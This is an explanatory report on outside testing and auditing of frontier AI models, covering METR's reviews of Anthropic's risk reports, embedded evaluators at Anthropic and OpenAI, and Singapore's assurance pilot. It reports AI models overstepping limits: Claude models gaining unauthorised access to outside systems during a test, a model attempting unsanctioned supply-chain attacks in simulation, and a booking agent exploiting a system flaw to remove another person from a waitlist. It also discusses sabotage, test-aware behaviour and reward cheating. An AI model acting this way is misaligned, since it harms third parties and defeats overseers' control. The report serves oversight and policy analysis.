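Mistakes in setting up a test can cause similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that another organisation had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

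AISI stopped the July tests and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole test, so nothing could affect the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the figures measure what the model attempts rather than what customers would see. Full simulation is safer for outsiders, but it may give a model more clues that it is in a test.

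### US access before release since June 2026

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the framework for these tests, and people disagree about whether it should be secret. CAISI appears to have a new name, since AISI refers to a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

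Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could tune their models to pass known tests and criminals could copy attacks that worked. But if the government publishes nothing, customers can't tell a model that did well from one that nobody tested. The government could withhold details of the tests and attacks and still publish which models it had tested, what access it had, and whether the developers had fixed any serious flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much of this in 2025 without publishing instructions for the attacks.

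Thirty days is also short compared with the roughly three months AISI spent on OpenAI's safeguards before GPT-5 came out in 2025. With weekly meetings, a 30-day period would allow about four rounds of attack and repair. It would suit a check for known weaknesses better than a search for new ones. CAISI's search for new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent took until after its release. OpenAI says continuing work can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release. Private reviewers can do some of that work, but Anthropic values government testers for their knowledge of intelligence analysis and other areas of national security.

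## Outside audits of the largest AI developers

Government testers look for ways to make a model misbehave, and private reviewers have also begun to examine developers' arguments that their models are safe. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published such a review on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

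The worry at a company like Anthropic is that a misaligned model, one that does not act as its developers intend, could use its access to internal systems to sabotage research, weaken its own safeguards or help a later model do the same.

### The claim that METR reviewed

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers its models up to 15 July. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report is 186 pages long and deals with three threats: misalignment, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support the old rating.

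The argument for that rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, which in plain terms are:

1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has missed.
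4. The expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards would probably stop known or situation-specific misalignment from causing a catastrophe.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop undiscovered misalignment that affects everything a model does.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately trained a model to misbehave is low.

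Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It says that each makes hidden, severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

That step depends on how independent the four kinds of evidence are. Suppose each would miss a serious problem half the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it recognises a test, all four could miss it nearly half the time. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the risk that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes or that their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow.

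Some of the safeguards in the fifth and sixth claims prevent an action, for example by confining a model to a closed computing environment or having someone review its code before use. Others search the records afterwards. Detecting a problem later can be enough if Anthropic can reverse the damage, but it is too late if someone has already stolen a copy of a model.

### Why METR agreed but was not satisfied

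The METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, which contained material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, and say none of them affected their conclusions.

Their best guess was that "low" was the right rating, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train the models to behave well. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

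A simplified calculation shows how a reviewer can accept the rating and reject much of the evidence:

risk = chance that a model could cause a catastrophe × chance that it would try × chance that the safeguards would fail

The figures below are invented. The optimistic column assumes a 10% chance that the model would try and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The pessimistic column assumes 50% and 100%.

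| Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk, optimistic | Risk, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 80% | 4% | 40% |

A weak model poses fairly little risk even if the company is badly wrong about the model's motives and the safeguards. The risk from a strong model depends almost entirely on those two factors, and the reviewers found the evidence about them inadequate. METR's agreement with the "low" rating therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little reassurance about their successors. A customer who read only that an outside reviewer had confirmed the rating could easily miss this.

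The public version of Anthropic's report also left out examples that made its monitoring look worse. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they could say so publicly without revealing the examples. This is one of the most useful things an outside reviewer can do, because readers of a redacted report normally can't tell whether the missing parts would reassure or alarm them.

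But reviewing a report can't establish that it is true. If Anthropic had miscounted its monitoring failures or left them out of the internal version too, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

In an undated post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. The October review examined a stated claim and reported a conclusion, as an audit would, but it lacked the independent checking of evidence that outsiders would need to rely on it as an audit.

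### More access can mean more redaction

METR has had deeper access at other times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR's *Updates* page also lists two exercises in which people attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and later one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. In each exercise, the testers found several new vulnerabilities that a reviewer would probably have missed by only reading the company's description of its monitoring.

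A critical review can also lead a developer to revise its report. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of the claims in Anthropic's February report about AI automating AI research. In the original version, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published an updated review alongside the original so that readers could see what had changed.

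METR returned to that subject in the autumn with much more evidence, including a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive unpublished data from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to recognise that a danger may be approaching. Anthropic sets this threshold itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had updated the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

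Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

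METR therefore knew more in November than in October, but its readers had to take more on trust. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. A second reviewer with the same access would help, because if the two interpreted the hidden evidence differently, the public would at least learn that the conclusion was debatable.

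Reviews of a single company also make it hard to compare developers. In early 2026 METR ran a broader assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies made no redactions that were important to the report's conclusions, apart from any it notes.

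### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company.

Suppose a developer claims that software monitors all the AI agents working inside the company. The last column gives invented examples of what an outsider could conclude:

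| Level | What the auditor does | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests a system, relying heavily on information from the company | The monitor caught most of the misbehaviour in the records that the company supplied |
| 2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's records and staff confirm that the main research teams use the monitor |
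| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines a wide range of systems and processes | The auditor checked the company's systems directly and found no important gap |
| 4 | Does enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No important unmonitored system exists, even if the company tried to hide one |

Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best auditing done at the time, which means that many outside assessments fell short of it. They recommended level 1 as a starting point for all developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

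Brundage and colleagues said levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Level 4 is so difficult because an auditor would need to know that the model under examination is the one the company uses, that nobody has edited the records, and that no other model is running on computers the auditor doesn't know about. Even if every record the auditor sees is accurate, the company could be hiding others. They want developers, governments and philanthropists to pay for research on these problems and for early trials.

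By these descriptions, METR's October review offered no more than level 1, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Its November work was closer to level 2 in its access to private information, but it covered only one type of risk. Brundage and colleagues want these companies' auditors to cover, between them, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A high level for one of these risks would be little evidence about the others.

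Some of the proposal's co-authors would benefit from it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI developers. Others work for UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Their interest is a reason to look carefully at recommendations that would increase demand for audits, such as making them a condition of government contracts. It matters less for the four levels, because they would also expose a weak audit by any of these organisations.

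### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. The two companies have since agreed to rather different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. METR had finished the October review under the older terms, which included a veto.

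Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each has a defined task:

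| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Agreed access or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and later the monitoring system | Samples of saved models, activity records and monitoring reports from that run |
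| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, found by analysing models' internal calculations | Researchers work within the company using Goodfire's software |

This access is deeper than what OpenAI described giving government testers in 2025, which did not include the training data. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The run uses reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A model trained this way can learn to earn the reward by cheating. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

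Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December. They can read the models' written reasoning in full, inspect many records from earlier training and tests, and run some of their own tests. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

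OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other private information. Transluce can disclose if the removals significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The public may therefore learn nothing about the newest model while OpenAI's staff and software already depend on it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can hear complaints about access or redactions.

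Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also weakens a good source of evidence, since an engineer may know about a shortcut that nobody wrote down. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the deal.

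OpenAI can ask reviewers to postpone publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings appear. Security researchers often work this way, as IQT Labs did when it found the flaw in Jupyter. A delay is easy to justify when publication would help an attacker, but harder when the finding is that a company's tests are poor, because customers may keep relying on those tests. After a long delay, the report could also appear when OpenAI has already replaced the model it covers.

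Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. METR also refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models for research. Turning down fees removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but somebody else must then pay for the work. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

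Goodfire's role looks less like an audit than the others do. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. The same article cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A reader looking for an independent verdict on OpenAI should give more weight to the other three, although OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire does not make its research wrong.

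NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

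### Are the reviewers too close to their hosts?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a polemical blog post written before the METR team started, rejects the comparison. The post raises several objections:

- METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies.
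- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- The free use of models that it accepts could be worth millions of dollars.
- Some of its funding comes indirectly from a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. That organisation's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

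The last objection, that the developer can end the reviewers' access and ignore their findings, is the hardest to answer. A US bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to correct a weakness. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic might get bad publicity for ending METR's access, but METR can't make Anthropic do anything. Reviewers who know that a harsh report could end their access may soften it without noticing.

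The evidence about money is weaker. Gyges admits that METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to the philanthropic organisation, and offers no proof that anyone intended the later grant to influence METR. The personal ties are a more ordinary problem. Accountants face strict rules about auditing people they have lived with or dated, and I see no obvious reason for AI reviewers to have looser ones. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who change jobs, but OpenAI also has to approve individual Transluce staff. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI doesn't also screen out difficult people.

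METR so far appears to be independent of Anthropic in its reviews. It has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, and that its models may have crossed a warning line. However, METR has agreed each time that the overall risk from the models in the August report was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

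The reply to Gyges is that reviewers without access would not be a meaningful check either, because they would learn too little. Members of the public could not have discovered that the examples missing from Anthropic's report were unfavourable. They also can't test how a company monitors its internal agents or examine a model it hasn't released. A fully independent outsider would often have to rely on documents the developer chose to publish. The organisations making this argument have an interest in it, since their work depends on access. Apollo, for example, argues that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators, and it also offers a product, Watcher. The examples from METR's reviews still support the argument.

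Access and independence can come from different groups. A developer could admit one team to gather evidence and let a different organisation, with no staff on the premises, check that team's reasoning. Public bodies could also choose and pay the reviewers, which would deal with Gyges's strongest objection while preserving the access.

Developers have security reasons for limiting the number of people involved. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public computer systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but every additional reviewer with access to secrets is a possible target. This risk is a good reason to have reviewers work on company premises and devices, but it does not justify controlling their conclusions.

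Even with better access and complete independence, auditors would face a scientific problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers can report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Reviewers of AI risk often have to rely on judgement because they lack the kind of agreed standards that financial auditors use to check accounts. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, warns that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. The warning is more persuasive because Cotra's employer, METR, could gain from such talk.

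Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards. That conflicts with the redactions METR accepted in November. As a compromise, developers could publish more about how they test for misalignment and how often the tests fail, while keeping secret the details that would help a competitor build a stronger model.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that reviewers need not only access but also expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so it has a stake in how companies choose them.

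### From voluntary reviews to legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI did not need a law to begin these programmes, but governments are starting to expect them. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge.

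The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, so a company could choose a large consultancy with little experience testing AI, a small research group that depends on the company for access, or a firm that also sells it other services. The phrase "auditors or evaluators" could also allow a brief set of tests instead of an examination of the whole company.

The accord's timetable has two dates, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI should still be under way on the first, and Apollo's four-month period will end after both. Companies may be able to name their reviewers by then, but the public will have seen only some of the findings.

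Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The audits begin in 2028. A covered developer will not be able to stop the audits after an unfavorable one, though it may still be able to change auditors.

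For now, AI developers largely define for themselves who is a suitable auditor. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in the most capable models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These conditions are sensible, but the company that sets them also decides whether a reviewer has met them. New York City's hiring law, which relies on unlicensed auditors, shows the danger of this arrangement.

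The AI Evaluator Forum, a body that sets standards for evaluators, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Transluce will use them to document its work at OpenAI. If other reviewers did the same, readers could compare their access, payment and freedom to publish. Disclosure would make it easier to see when a developer has chosen a lenient auditor, though it would not prevent that choice.

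Brundage and colleagues want a stronger system with two parts. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and for particular specialities, so that an expert in biological risks need not also be an expert in computer security. A separate non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation for poor work. The government would approve the body's standards. They model the body on the PCAOB, which inspects the accountancy firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges.

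They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for the auditor that asks for the least access. They suggest urgently looking for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company they audit. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund, and the oversight body could assign the auditors.

Strict rules on independence would at first make competent auditors harder to find. Few people know enough about the most capable models to audit them, and many of those who do have worked at the companies that build them, have friends there or hope to be hired by them. An accreditation body that excluded everyone with such ties might have to approve independent auditors who can't recognise a misleading test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia to combine their expertise. A former employee of a developer could then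 advise on technical questions while people without ties to the company decide the report's conclusions.

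## Whether early testing wins the confidence of buyers and the public

Governments and testing firms often argue that people will buy and use AI more readily if somebody has tested it first. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that assurance can increase confidence in AI systems and so support adoption and economic growth. The economic reasoning is plausible, and people do tell researchers that checks would reassure them. But none of the surveys, experiments and trials described below measured whether tested products sold better or gained more public trust.

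### The argument from hidden quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explained how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Buyers cannot see how good a model is.
2. Careful developers therefore cannot charge more for their care.
3. A credible test makes the difference visible.
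4. Buyers, insurers and investors act on the result.

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that summarises medical reports. A carefully built one would be worth £100,000 a year and a carelessly built one £40,000, but both look impressive in demonstrations. If half the tools on sale are carefully built, the hospital should pay no more than the average, £70,000. A developer who needs £80,000 a year to supply a carefully built tool can't sell it at that price and gives up. Soon only carelessly built tools are left, and the price falls to £40,000. A reliable test would let the careful developer charge up to £100,000, which leaves as much as £20,000 a year to pay for the test.

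In practice, a model's quality is only partly hidden from buyers. The hospital can try the tool on its own old reports and count the mistakes, but it can't easily discover what personal data the model memorised, whether somebody poisoned the training data, or how the tool handles a case that comes up once in ten thousand reports. The argument is therefore stronger for privacy and security than for everyday accuracy.

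Careful developers can also win buyers' confidence in other ways. A well-known company can rely on its reputation, and a rich one can promise to pay for any damage its mistakes cause. Testing should help most when a developer is small and has neither advantage, but small developers are also the least able to afford it.

In theory, voluntary testing could spread by itself. Once the best developers publish their results, buyers start to suspect those who publish nothing, so the next best have to publish too. This works only if buyers can infer something from the absence of results, and in New York City people can't conclude anything about an employer from a missing bias audit.

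### What a pass is worth

The third premise requires that a bad product would fail the test. If s is the share of products that are sound, p the share of sound products that pass, and q the share of unsound products that pass, then:

chance that a product that passed is sound = (s × p) ÷ [s × p + (1 − s) × q]

Suppose half of all tools are sound and 95% of those pass:

| Unsound tools that pass | Chance that a tool that passed is sound |
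|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 54% |

Without any test, the chance is 50%. If a hospital feels 90% sure whenever it sees a pass, its confidence is justified for the strict test but far too high for the easy one. The easy test may even leave the hospital worse off if staff stop checking summaries they would otherwise have read carefully.

Buyers seldom know how many bad products a test lets through, and developers can increase that number. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the British research institute found that developers could game existing methods such as red-teaming and benchmarking.

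### Insurers, investors and government buyers

An insurer could be a better judge of a test than a hospital, because it pays when things go wrong and can compare claims across many customers to learn whether tested products lead to fewer of them. If they do, it could charge owners of tested products less, which would reward care even if the hospital never read a test report. But this takes years of claims, and developers may have replaced the models by then.

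Insurers can also refuse to cover AI at all, in which case they have no reason to ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. A government department is also a large enough customer to change what a developer does. Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy from the largest AI developers to insist on explicit cover for AI risks and to require audits, especially for systems used in health and defence.

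Investors have mixed motives, because a scandal can destroy the value of their shares, but so can a rival that releases its model first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that investors and insurers help pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. Their proposals don't settle whether an AI audit would lead insurers to lower prices or investors to put in more money.

### Singapore's pilot

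In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's communications and media regulator IMDA, began a trial of outside testing. One of its aims was to show companies how such testing could build trust and help them adopt generative AI widely. The foundation paired 17 organisations that used or supplied generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Germany.

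The applications included an airport chatbot, a coding assistant, a scam checker and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve were for internal users and five for the public. Each tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran the application, and had to test the whole application rather than only its language model. The pilot did not examine how companies managed development, so it consisted of third-party tests rather than full audits.

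Sixteen of the pilot's 17 applications were already live when tested, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. The pilot therefore shows more about testing a finished product than about testing a model during development.

The organisations with applications, which the report calls deployers, chose which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy came up in 15 cases, harmful content in nine, unfair bias in five, and security and inappropriate disclosure of data in three each. These organisations were themselves buyers of language models, and they mostly wanted to know whether their applications worked. If testers examine what customers ask for, privacy and security may get the least attention, although customers find them the hardest to check for themselves.

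### What the testers ran into

Thirteen of the 17 cases had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot needed questions that nobody had yet asked it. The firm Guardrails AI simulated realistic customers. Another firm, PRISM Eval, used automated red-teaming and had a language model grade the chatbot's replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information (AI Verify Foundation, *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails*, 2025).

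Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare failures. If a tool fails at rate r, the chance that n random cases include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a tool fails once in every 1,000 uses, a test of 300 cases has only a 26% chance of including a failure, so the tool would probably look perfect. Even specialists can misjudge how many tests they need. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 random prompts would catch it only 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on likely weak spots, as Guardrails AI did with its simulated customers.

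The pilot's hospital case shows another way a faulty tool can pass a test. Changi General Hospital had built a tool that reads colonoscopy and laboratory reports, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return. The consultancy SoftServe compared the tool's output with experts' answers for about 100 old reports. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) reports that the tool sometimes made the right recommendation even though it had extracted the facts wrongly.

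This can happen because several facts may each lead to the same advice. If a patient has one large polyp and the tool miscounts the small ones, the large one alone may still produce the right return date. In a patient with only small polyps, the same mistake could delay an examination. SoftServe found the fault by checking the facts separately, which a tester who checked only the final advice would have missed. The two teams together spent only about 30 hours on the testing.

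Testers and deployers also had to decide what counted as a failure. Knovel Engineering tested an assistant for HTX, Singapore's science and technology agency for homeland security. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025), the assistant often drew conclusions that the source documents did not state, and it was hard to tell useful inferences from invented ones. Two competent testers could therefore give such a tool different scores. Some participants wanted standards strict enough that any two testers would get the same result on the same system.

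Almost every tester used language models to grade some of the answers, because human experts were too slow and too busy to grade them all. Most compared a sample of the grades with experts' judgements. A partner at PwC warned that a grading model from the same family as the application's model might be biased towards the application, though PwC had not seen this happen in its own work.

### What the participants gained

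Participants mostly described practical lessons. The hospital case suggested that scoring each extracted fact separately would help staff improve the tool, and that the tool should quote the passage behind each fact so a doctor could check it quickly. Testers learned that they needed experts at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. In many cases the exercise took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a medium-sized company could probably manage.

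These gains are useful, but they do not measure public trust. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so they could not report how many applications did well or whether anyone fixed the faults. They also reported no survey of the patients, travellers and bank staff who used the applications. The participants had volunteered, and the testers were looking for customers, so both had reasons to speak well of testing.

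In July 2025 the AI Verify Foundation replaced the pilot with a permanent programme. Its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) offers companies an "opportunity to showcase your effort", while the test results stay confidential between the company and its tester. Companies must publish some details of how they tested, but not how well the product performed. Confidentiality probably makes them more willing to look for faults. But a company can also advertise its participation after a poor result, so customers can't use participation to tell a good product from a bad one.

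### Vouching for the testers

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The newer applications included a hiring agent, a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

Singapore then turned to the problem that the quality of testers is hidden too, which people who argue from hidden quality tend to overlook. According to The Edge Singapore, companies hear that they should test their AI, but many don't know who is qualified to do it. A careless tester can charge less than a careful one and is more likely to give a favorable result. If buyers can't tell the difference, careless testers may drive out careful ones, as happens with developers.

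The foundation responded by accrediting testers, and on 14 October 2026 it named the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Firms with those names had all worked as testers in the pilot. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that applicants undergo technical, operational and financial checks. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the head of IMDA stressed that accreditation covers particular skills and does not mean a firm can test every kind of AI.

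On the same day, IMDA published guidance on testing agents. The guidance calls for testers to examine what an agent did during a task, including which information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. In one case IMDA cited, an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list.

Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard should make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Britain has considered several ways of vouching for AI assurance firms, but each has drawbacks. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* mentions the cost of certification for firms and the risk that fixed standards would soon be outdated.

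### What people say about checks, and what they do

In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if mechanisms were in place to assure its responsible use. These mechanisms included monitoring for accuracy, independent ethical review and certification, so the survey did not measure how much an outside audit alone would increase trust. The question also made it easy to agree, since few people would say a safety check made them trust something less. KPMG sells AI assurance, which is a further reason for caution.

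The next survey in the series covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 66% of people used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least some people used AI without being willing to trust it. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* adds that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

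These figures weaken the case that trust drives buying. A company might use a tool because it is cheap or because competitors use it, whatever its staff think of it, so raising trust might make little difference to sales. If people already rely on unchecked output, a certificate could encourage them to check even less. The survey recorded what people said they did, so their real habits may be better or worse.

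Experiments can separate the effect of a label from people's general opinion of AI. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census, about hypothetical uses of AI with low and high stakes. In the survey, a certification label significantly increased participants' trust and their stated willingness to use the AI, particularly when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but would do less to ease worries about the model's performance.

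This experiment is the most direct evidence that telling the public about an audit can raise trust. It does not show that audits sell products, because the participants did not have to spend money, share their own data or live with the AI's decision. It also could not show whether their greater trust was warranted, because the label was not attached to a real product.

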